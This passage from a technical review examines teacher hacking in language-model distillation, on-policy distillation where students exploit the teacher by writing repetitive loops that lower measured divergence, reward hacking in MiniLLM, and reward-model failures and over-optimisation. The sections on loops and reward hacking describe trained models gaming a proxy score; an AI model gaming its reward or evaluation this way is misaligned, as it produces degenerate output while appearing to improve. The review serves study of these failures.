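In the first three rows, the training loss and the distance from the teacher were almost the same for all three datasets, but the distance from the oracle was greater when there were fewer prompts. A developer without an oracle would have had no reason to prefer 200,000 prompts to 40,000.

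The differences between the three runs were modest. On the published plot, the axis for distance from the oracle spans only about 18.8 to 20.8, so the runs can't have differed by much more than 10% on that measure. The axis for distance from the teacher spans about 8.9 to 17.8.

Reducing the number of prompts did similar harm in instruction following but made almost no difference in translation. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that the translation prompts, which are short sentences, had little diversity to begin with. A fifth of the translation set is 90,000 prompts and a fifth of the instruction set is 100,000, so the number of prompts remaining does not explain the difference. The instruction set draws on more than 1,600 tasks, so a student may need more prompts when they vary more. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, including length.

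A statistical result helps to explain the central comparison. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, consider a dataset with $N_p$ prompts and $K$ responses to each. They ask how far the average loss on such a dataset is likely to stray, by chance, from its true average. For any fixed model, the variance is

$$\frac{V_x}{N_p}+\frac{V_{y|x}}{N_pK}.$$

Here $V_x$ measures how much the loss varies between prompts, and $V_{y|x}$ how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. If the total number of responses is fixed at $N = N_pK$, the variance is $(K V_x + V_{y|x})/N$. Going from one response per prompt to five multiplies the prompt term by five and leaves the response term unchanged. Adding responses while keeping all the prompts shrinks only the response term, so the gains diminish.

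For example, if $V_{y|x}$ is four times $V_x$, then in units of $V_x/N$ the variance is 5 with one response to every prompt. It rises to 9 with five responses to a fifth of the prompts, and falls to about 2.3 with three responses to every prompt. This ranking matches the experimental results. In the translation task, extra responses were especially helpful and using fewer prompts did little harm, which is consistent with the formula if $V_x$ was small there.

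Developers often have to pay more for a prompt than for a response. If a prompt costs $C_p$ and a response $C_r$, Amin and colleagues show that the variance is lowest for a given budget when the number of responses per prompt is

$$K^\star=\sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}.$$

With the same fourfold ratio and prompts that cost 25 times as much as responses, the best number of responses per prompt is 10. The advice from Tiapkin and colleagues to favour more prompts applies when the developer already has the prompts and pays only for responses.

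The formula describes the noise in a finite sample, which would be there even if the teacher were perfect, and has no term for the teacher's mistakes. If this noise causes most of the harm from using fewer prompts, much of what Tiapkin and colleagues call teacher hacking may be a kind of overfitting.

### Overfitting or exploitation

In the example with two answers, the student goes wrong because it imitates the teacher too well. This doesn't match the experiment, where students trained on fresh responses ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle than students trained on a fixed dataset. If close imitation had caused the harm, the students trained on fresh responses should have ended up further from the oracle.

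Memorisation is a more likely cause. After 50 passes, a student may be far too confident in the responses it has seen. The proxy evaluates the student on new responses from the teacher, which probably resemble the stored ones. The gold measure uses responses from the oracle, including some that the teacher would rarely write, and overconfidence worsens the score more on those. This would be a failure of response coverage, which would explain why fresh responses prevent it.

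Tiapkin and colleagues do have a good reason to distinguish their result from ordinary overfitting. They measured both distances on validation data, and the student's distance from the teacher was still falling after its distance from the oracle had begun to rise. In ordinary overfitting, both distances would rise. The proxy and the gold measure did diverge, but it is less clear that the teacher's errors were responsible. Training a student on a fixed set of the oracle's own responses could test this. If that student's distance from the oracle rose by as much after the same number of epochs, the teacher's errors would not be needed to explain the effect.

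Even with fresh responses, a student large enough to copy the teacher perfectly would eventually be as far from the oracle as the teacher is. If it had been closer earlier in training, its distance from the oracle would have to rise. The students in these experiments had not reached that point after 50 epochs, and may have been too small ever to reach it.

### The learning curve as a warning sign

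Developers don't normally have an oracle, so a warning sign in the proxy itself would be valuable. Tiapkin and colleagues found one in the shape of the learning curve. With fresh responses, the distance from the teacher followed a polynomial law, roughly

$$\mathrm{dist}(p^{(k)},p_t)\approx a\,k^{-b},$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and it means that every doubling of the training time cuts the distance by the same percentage. If $b$ were 0.2, for example, each doubling would cut it by 13%. With the fixed dataset, the curve departed from the straight line at about the time that teacher hacking appeared.

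A developer could fit a line to the early part of training and stop when the curve departs from it, though the curve could also bend for other reasons, such as ordinary overfitting or a student reaching the limit of its capacity. This test would not have helped much in the central comparison, where the curves for the three datasets were nearly the same and only the distance from the oracle showed the extra harm from having fewer prompts. A bend in the curve is better evidence that a fixed dataset has been used for too long than that it contains too few prompts.

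### The number of prompts and their variety

Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that data diversity is the key factor in preventing teacher hacking, but their experiment varied the number of prompts, not the range of subjects. A random fifth of the news articles contains much the same mix of politics, sport and crime as the full set. A subject that accounts for one article in a thousand would have about 200 articles in the full set and 40 in the smallest one. Prompt coverage, in the sense of the kinds of prompt and their relative frequencies, therefore hardly changed.

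The experiment doesn't test prompt shift either, because the evaluation prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts. To test it, an experimenter could leave out sports articles during distillation and then measure both distances on sports articles alone. Such a test might show a larger benefit from broad prompts than Tiapkin and colleagues found, or that the teacher is unreliable on subjects its own training left out.

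Some evidence suggests that the kind of prompt can matter more than the number, although it comes from students that learn from their own fresh responses rather than from a fixed dataset. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one with 4 billion parameters, using 48 prompts per run. The student scored 42.8% on competition maths when the prompts were difficult maths problems and 31.1% when they were grade-school problems. Training longer on the grade-school problems to match the number of tokens did not close the gap. With another teacher and the total number of responses held constant, training on a single prompt gave 44.7% and training on 3,840 prompts gave 46.8%.

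### Later experiments with larger models

T5 models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the tasks mostly require short answers. Later experiments have used larger models that write long chains of reasoning, but they measure accuracy on test questions rather than distance from an oracle.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the central comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They spread a fixed number of attempts by a 4-billion-parameter teacher over different numbers of maths problems, from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 with four each. They kept only the attempts that reached the right answer. Across four student models and five maths tests, average accuracy was almost the same however many problems the attempts covered.

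This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Yu and colleagues trained for three epochs, and Tiapkin and colleagues saw no harm that early either. Yu and colleagues also removed wrong answers, and with them many of the teacher's errors. Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure to detect teacher hacking. In another of their experiments, students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers were 97.7% as accurate on maths as students trained only on correct ones. If such a large fault in the data barely changes accuracy, then measuring accuracy could easily miss the subtler differences that an oracle reveals.

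Many passes over a few examples can even help. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on written-out reasoning from stronger models. With the same number of training updates, 128 passes over 400 examples gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher than one pass over 51,200, even though the loss on held-out examples rose. This is the reverse of teacher hacking, since the student got better at solving problems while imitating the stronger models less closely. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Models completed only 24% of their answers after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32.

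The same study suggests that the value of extra prompts depends on the teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues used two teachers, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, to write solutions to maths problems. The table gives the student's average accuracy when they quadrupled the number of examples and kept the number of passes the same:

| Passes | Examples | With the 8-billion-parameter teacher | With the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher |
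|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 400 | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 200 | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| 32 | 800 | 30.1% | 20.2% |

The extra examples clearly helped with the stronger teacher. With the weaker teacher, they made little difference to accuracy, and the highest share of questions the student solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. Broader data from a poor supervisor may give the student more of the same errors to learn, though these runs had no oracle to confirm this.

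Wang and colleagues also tested having the student reuse responses, and got different results from two pairs of models. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, using each batch of responses four times instead of once lowered the student's average score on four tests from 51.8% to 48.5%, with most of the loss coming from a single coding test. With a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, the student that reused responses scored slightly higher than one that saw about four times as many fresh responses. Fresh responses are therefore not always better, and they carry a risk when the student writes them. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that a student can lower its measured distance from the teacher by repeating the same phrase.

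## Distillation on the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. Tiapkin and colleagues found that this prevented teacher hacking in their small T5 models. In 2026, researchers working with larger models found that on-policy distillation can also cause teacher hacking. Some students learn to repeat themselves endlessly, and their measured distance from the teacher falls as they do.

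### How on-policy distillation works

One step of training has four parts:

1. The developers take a prompt from the training set.
2. The student writes a response.
3. The teacher processes the prompt and response together. For each token the student wrote, it gives a probability based on the prompt and the student's text up to that point.
4. An update raises the student's probability of writing the tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers its probability of writing the others.

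The usual objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\;y\sim\pi_s(\cdot|x)}\Big[\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_s(y_i|x,y_{<i})}{\pi_t(y_i|x,y_{<i})}\Big],$$

where $\pi_s$ is again the student and $\pi_t$ the teacher, but the student now writes the response $y$. In the forward version, which Tiapkin and colleagues mainly used, the teacher's probabilities come first. Forward KL penalises the student for neglecting what the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalises it for writing what the teacher wouldn't.

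A common form of the update, which *Mismatch Matters* uses, gives each token the score

$$a_i=\log\frac{\pi_t(y_i|x,y_{<i})}{\pi_s(y_i|x,y_{<i})}.$$

If the teacher gives a token 40% probability and the student gives it 20%, the score is +0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student 50%, the score is −1.61 and the update makes it less likely. If both give it 99%, the score is zero and nothing changes. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary or for a few likely tokens, so the student can also learn about tokens it didn't write.

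The method is attractive mainly because the student trains on the kind of text it will have to continue once deployed. A student trained only on the teacher's responses doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token, and everything from the first mistake onwards is unusable. On average, it would lose about 5 tokens of a 100-token response and about 19 of a 200-token response. If it could recover immediately, it would lose an average of only 0.1 tokens of the shorter response and 0.2 of the longer one.

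*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this argument to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert advises a learner in the situations the learner gets itself into. DAgger's guarantee holds only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

The method is now a standard part of training for several large open-weight models. *Mismatch Matters* lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, which come from four Chinese companies.

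### Repetition as an exploit

*Mismatch Matters* used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompts were about 17,000 maths problems. Training used each problem once, and the student wrote four responses to each, of up to 7,168 tokens per response.

The researchers had the student answer a fixed set of these problems at several points in training. The share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. In later tests, the trained student answered a question about the domain of $\log x^2$ with a sensible paragraph, which it then repeated 399 times without giving a final answer. On a question about resonance, it found the right answer early, but then invented and answered 149 "subproblems" and ended with a wrong final answer.

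Two further experiments examined how the teacher responds to loops. In the first, the researchers took the repeating text from real loops and built contexts with different numbers of copies. Sixteen copies reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63 and made the teacher's predictions more certain. In the second, they cut off looping responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher continue them, always choosing its most likely next token. The teacher kept the loop going in 93% of cases, counting a loop as continued if at least 80% of the eight-token sequences the teacher wrote had already appeared near the end of the student's text. Choosing tokens this way tends to encourage repetition, so the figure might be lower with random sampling.

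After sixteen copies of a sentence, a seventeenth is likely, so the teacher's output is reasonable as a prediction. The error is using predictability as a measure of quality.

A rough calculation shows how much a loop can lower the objective. Suppose the models' divergence is 0.05 per token in ordinary text, so a 1,000-token answer has a total of 50. If the student instead writes 100 ordinary tokens, for a total of 5, and then repeats them until the answer reaches 1,000 tokens, the first repetition is unexpected and adds another 5. The remaining copies add almost nothing, so the total is about 10.

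This does not fully explain how training produces the loops. The update scores each token separately, so the first repetition gets no credit for the agreement that follows. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. When most scores are negative, training mainly lowers probabilities, and it lowers them least for text the teacher prefers.

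They found that the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gave high scores to looping text even before the student was trained. They sampled responses from the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before training and ranked them by the average score the teacher gave their tokens. The top-ranked responses were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

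### What the proposed correction changed

*Mismatch Matters* found that ordinary on-policy distillation did not improve the student's accuracy. It proposes a correction, TIDE, that gives no weight to tokens on which the student and teacher agree and concentrates on two kinds of disagreement.

One kind is a token that the student generated but to which the teacher assigns a very low probability. The ordinary score $a_i$ for such a token can be arbitrarily negative, and the most negative 1% of tokens contributed nearly half the total gradient. TIDE replaces the score with $2(e^{a_i/2}-1)$, which is close to $a_i$ when the disagreement is small but never falls below −2.

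The other kind is a token that the teacher considers likely and the student considers unlikely. When the teacher's most likely token was not among the student's top 16, the student typically gave it a probability of about 0.02%. At that rate, the student would produce the token on average once in about 5,000 attempts at the same position, so TIDE trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

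The table gives averages over nine maths benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Responses with no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,465 | About 57% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers, no teacher | 16.3% | 5,261 | 17.1% |
| TIDE, with a quarter of the usual weight on neglected tokens | 20.1% | 26,900 | About 42% |
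| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 | 5.4% |

TIDE cut the average length to about a third of that under ordinary distillation. (The paper's abstract gives a 3.6-fold reduction, but these figures give 3.1.) The teacher scored 36.6%, so a large part of its ability still didn't transfer.

The version of TIDE with less weight on neglected tokens was almost as accurate as the full version, even though its responses were nearly four times as long. Removing the loops therefore can't be the main reason for the gain in accuracy. Perhaps the student loops mostly on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

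### The same problem in MiniLLM

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) noticed that students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, which they called reward hacking. To make the student less likely to produce degenerate text, they drew each training token from a mixture of the student's and teacher's predictions, with 20% of the weight on the teacher.

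In tests with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student, removing the mixing reduced overlap with reference answers, measured by Rouge-L, from 24.6 to 20.4. Without a separate correction for length, it fell to 14.7, because adding up the scores over a response favoured short or even empty answers. In both cases the reverse KL still decreased during training.

Cui and colleagues later tried another remedy, excluding from the update any response that reached the length limit. Only about 10% of the responses remained, but average accuracy on four maths competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was only half a percentage point.

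The problem also occurs in much larger students and outside maths. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air became severely repetitive while learning to carry out coding tasks, even as its distillation loss fell overall.

### Why Tiapkin and colleagues found no such problem

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Tiapkin and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | *Mismatch Matters* |
|---|---|---|---|
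| Result with student-written text | No teacher hacking | Repetition, unless countermeasures were used | Loops in about half of responses |
| Task | Summaries, translation, instructions | Instructions | Maths |
| Student | T5, up to 250 million parameters | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters |
| Preparation | Fine-tuning on the oracle's responses | Fine-tuning on reference responses | None |
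| Loss | Mainly forward KL, over the whole vocabulary | Reverse KL, with credit for later tokens | Reverse KL, on the sampled tokens only |
| Gold measure | Distance from the oracle | Overlap with reference answers | Correct answers |

The student's preparation is the explanation with the best experimental support. Cui and colleagues kept the same teacher and prompts but started from a student already trained on written solutions. This student rarely produced the long, repetitive responses that the teacher scored highly, and it never collapsed. But preparation can't fully protect a student, because the students in *MiniLLM* had also been fine-tuned.

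The direction of the KL divergence alone does not explain the conflict. Tiapkin and colleagues also saw no teacher hacking when they used reverse KL with student-written responses. The details of the loss may matter more. In *SWE-OPD*, GLM-4.5-Air became repetitive under a reverse KL loss restricted to a few tokens at each position, but not under an alternative loss, though the restricted loss worked well for a Qwen student.

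Forward KL can also fail. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) describes repetition loops in self-distillation with a clipped loss. In self-distillation the teacher is a version of the student, and clipping limits extreme loss values. Late in training, at the first repeated copy, the student gave only 41–70% as much probability as the teacher to leaving the loop. The teacher's probabilities contained a useful correction at that point, but the clipped loss did not transfer it to the student.

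Response length is a plausible explanation, because a loop must repeat for a while before it becomes predictable, and a one-sentence summary or translation leaves little room for that. This remains untested, since neither *Mismatch Matters* nor Cui and colleagues varied only the length limit. The difference in architecture is also untested. T5 processes the prompt in a separate part of the network, whereas GPT-2 and Qwen3 process the prompt and response as one sequence.

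The amount of training suggests the opposite, because Tiapkin and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, while the student in *Mismatch Matters* developed its loops within one.

The T5 experiments might also have missed some repetition. Their main gold measure tests the student on text that the oracle wrote, so it can't detect loops in the student's own text. Their reverse KL measure uses the student's text, but the oracle is also a language model and might assign a loop as high a probability as the teacher does. Counting repetitions in the T5 students' responses would show whether these measures missed any.

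### The prompts do not determine the contexts

A prompt set determines only the beginning of each context the teacher evaluates, and the student generates the rest. The prompt factor in the coverage ratio can therefore be 1 while the response factor is very large.

The clearest evidence comes from a second pair of models in *Mismatch Matters*, in which the 1.5-billion-parameter student's predictions were already close to its teacher's. Ordinary on-policy distillation on the same maths problems raised the student's accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7% and shortened its responses from 12,543 tokens to 7,657. The same prompts therefore led to steady improvement with this pair and endless loops with the other. Overuse of the prompts cannot explain the loops, since training used each problem only once.

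Broader prompts could still help if they made the student loop less often, but these experiments did not vary the prompts while keeping the models the same. More prompts of the same kind would probably produce more of the same loops. Methods that give the teacher less weight when it is uncertain would not help much either, because the teacher becomes more certain as a loop continues.

On-policy distillation solves the student's problem of unfamiliar contexts partly by shifting it to the teacher, which must now judge text it would rarely write. With Cui and colleagues' ranking, a developer can check how well the teacher does this before training by sampling responses from the student, sorting them by the teacher's score, and reading the ones at the top. Testing the teacher's own answers does not reveal this, however many prompts are used.

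## Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A reward model usually has to score prompts and responses that differ from its training data. In an early experiment, new responses reduced accuracy more than new prompts did, but the new prompts were translations that asked for the same thing as the originals. When a new prompt changes which response is best, even strong reward models often choose the wrong one.

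### Separating the two shifts

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed prompts and responses separately. Their reward model had learned to compare English summaries, so each prompt was a text and each response a summary of it. They machine-translated the test prompts, the test responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results:

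| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the summary that people preferred. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. If the model is 80% confident about a group of pairs and correct on 60% of them, the gap is 20 percentage points.

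Guessing would be right half the time. Translating the prompts removed 9% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the responses removed 30%.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a moderate share of the words in the responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the responses were close to gibberish. Training changes a policy's responses gradually, so the moderate case is probably more relevant to RLHF.

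Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than expected. The reward model could apparently tell good summaries from bad ones without a readable text to check them against. This made it robust to new prompts, but might also lead it to give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong text.

The experiment tested only one reward model on one task. Machine translation may also have made the two summaries harder to tell apart, which would lower the accuracy of even a perfect judge.

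Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used real differences between datasets. They compared ordinary, explicit reward models with the ones that direct preference optimisation (DPO) implies. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy it trains can serve as one, with the reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

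A response gets a high reward if DPO training made it more likely.

They fitted both kinds of reward model to three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each reward model then judged new pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and language model, the explicit models' accuracy fell from 76.6% on their own dataset to 66.3% on the others, and the implied models' fell from 76.7% to 63.5%.

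These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so Lin and colleagues also tested prompt and response shifts separately. For the prompt shift, the reward models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and scored summaries of news articles. For the response shift, they scored new responses from Llama 3 8B models to a familiar kind of prompt. The explicit model did better in both tests. But the tests involve different tasks and raters, so they cannot show which shift does more harm.

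A reward model can sometimes do as well on an unfamiliar dataset as a model trained on that dataset. A 2-billion-parameter explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a large dataset with prompts from many sources, chose the preferred response in 74.4% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, while a model trained on Chatbot Arena itself scored 74.1%. UltraFeedback has about 15 times as many comparisons, so its size or breadth may have made up for the mismatch. But on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements of chatbot conversations, the UltraFeedback model scored only 58.0%, compared with 70.4% for a model trained on HH-RLHF.

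### Success on new topics and failure on probes

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for fine-tuning a reward model and another for testing it. Some of the shifts are extreme. In one, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to judge answers to Python programming problems correctly judged about 84% of pairs of answers on US history.

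Other shifts test for particular mistakes, such as favouring flattery or common misconceptions. In one, the prompt offers the responder $100 or some other reward for disobeying the instruction. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher.

In ordinary training pairs, the better response usually follows the instruction and resembles what a helpful person might write online, so a reward model could learn either feature and fit the data equally well. The offer of $100 separates the two features, since many people would take the money.

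Clymer and colleagues found some evidence that reward models learn the second feature. They compared the fine-tuned LLaMA model with a simple rule that picks whichever response the original language model finds more predictable. The fine-tuned model agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. The reason is uncertain. If the model had learned during fine-tuning that predictable responses tend to be right, it should have followed the rule most closely after training on data where the rule worked well, but this correlation was weak, at 0.2.

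Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probes. Clymer and colleagues also tried several other ways of adapting the model, some of which use its internal activations directly. On six of 15 selected difficult shifts, even the best method was close to chance or below it.

These results suggest that adding topics is not enough. If the better response is both obedient and typical on every topic, more topics won't clarify which of the two features the reward model should learn. Developers need some pairs in which the features conflict, and those could all come from a single topic.

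### Prompts that change which response is best

Translating a prompt doesn't change which response is best, but two people may ask about the same thing and want different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how reward models handle this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in style, such as formality, length and technical detail. The models then wrote, for each response, a user request for which it was the best fit.

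In one example, the prompts ask what "armed robbery" means. One asks for a precise legal definition, and the best response is short and formal. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, and the best response is long and casual.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would therefore choose correctly for exactly one request in four and get exactly half of the pairs right. Zhou and Li also wrote each request in three ways and recorded how often all three produced the same ranking:

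| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, a general language model asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to do the same | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The highest scores among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on sets of four. Explicit reward models again did better than implicit ones. With the same underlying language model, an explicit reward model judged 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for a DPO policy.

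The requests and responses are synthetic, and real users may care less about style. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher score leads to a better policy. But if a reward model's scores often don't reflect what the user asked for, training the policy on more varied prompts will not teach it to adapt to them.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how preference data affect over-optimisation in 2022, using their setup in which a large reward model supplies the true scores. They found that the true reward $R$ depends on $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, roughly as

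$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from exploiting the proxy. Under best-of-N, true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would therefore double the peak reward.

They then varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many was much better. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

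The same paper helps explain which errors cause the downturn. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. Such noise reduces the gain in true reward but never turns it into a loss. True reward did fall in the experiments, so the proxies must have had errors of some other kind.

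Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Training sets ranged from 2 to 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The experimenters applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average true reward at any N.

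This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, so returns diminish quickly. By this formula, raising the peak as much again as it rose between 600 and 6,000 comparisons would require a total of about 85,000. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

The paper derives the formula from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$, then no method can gain more than

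$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ responses, and only about $2pM$ of them are relevant to a new prompt. A policy can do no better than choose the best of those, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

The paper concludes that the permitted divergence should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. For best-of-N, that means roughly a tenfold increase in N.

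In this model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise to new responses, so the formula's close fit is somewhat surprising and may not have the cause the paper proposes. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of more prompts from that of more comparisons, because each new prompt added 300 comparisons.

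### Better labels and more varied responses

Extra comparisons can also be nearly useless. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million with the help of human annotators, language models and earlier reward models. In a test with a preliminary version of the collection, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on their initial reward model, while adding selected pairs steadily raised the average benchmark score. About 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

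Many of the rejected pairs seem to have had usable prompts and responses but the wrong labels. When the researchers reversed those labels and put the pairs back, scores improved further.

A smaller experiment tested the labelling method. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs with similar mixes of tasks, and each set served to improve a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score afterwards |
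|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on judging it | 72.1 |
| Also a full checking procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The selected data also reduced a shared error. Skywork's earlier and new reward models were both built on Llama 3.1 8B. In one benchmark's difficult category, where style favours the wrong answer, the earlier model chose correctly 49.3% of the time and the new one 86.5%. However, the new model picked the right response in only 46.6% of RMGAP's sets of four. Learning to ignore style when it is irrelevant may not help a reward model recognise when the user has asked for a particular style.

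More varied responses can help too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a pool of 30 language models to write responses, then trained policies with DPO on the resulting comparisons. Using only the 15 largest models made the policies substantially worse. A pool of ten, the five largest and the five smallest, was competitive with all 30. Comparisons between uniformly good responses may contain too little information about what makes a response bad.

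Improved labels are the best supported of these explanations for better results. None of these experiments changed the range of prompts while keeping the responses and the labelling method fixed, so the effect of prompt variety alone is still unknown.

### Benchmark scores and RLHF results

Most of these gains are in benchmark accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well a reward model works in RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

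The researchers then tested whether the scores predict results in use. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the choices. They also used 17 reward models in RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the runs started from the same policy, a version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 across nine tasks.

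The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are preference datasets. The Skywork dataset is earlier and much smaller than the set of 26 million pairs.

| Reward model built on | Comparisons | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
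| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Adding the Skywork comparisons to the Tulu ones broadened the data and raised the benchmark score but made almost no difference to the policy. Using only the Skywork comparisons produced worse policies. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a shift in prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu dataset. But that dataset also contains responses from the Tulu model, so the Skywork reward models were less familiar with both the policy's prompts and its responses.

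The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores but produced the weakest policies. They had been trained on the Tulu comparisons, so prompt coverage cannot explain this. Malik and colleagues recommend building the reward model on the same model family as the policy. They also found that reward models tend to give higher scores to text from the model they were built on, though they did not show that this caused the weak results.

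A very low benchmark score still predicted a poor policy. The three poor reward models scored between 6.1 and 42.0 on the benchmark, and their policies scored between 38.0 and 56.4. Above 42.0, the benchmark was little help in choosing a reward model for PPO.

These results measure how good a policy can become, not how well a reward model resists exploitation. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the table would not show any later decline.

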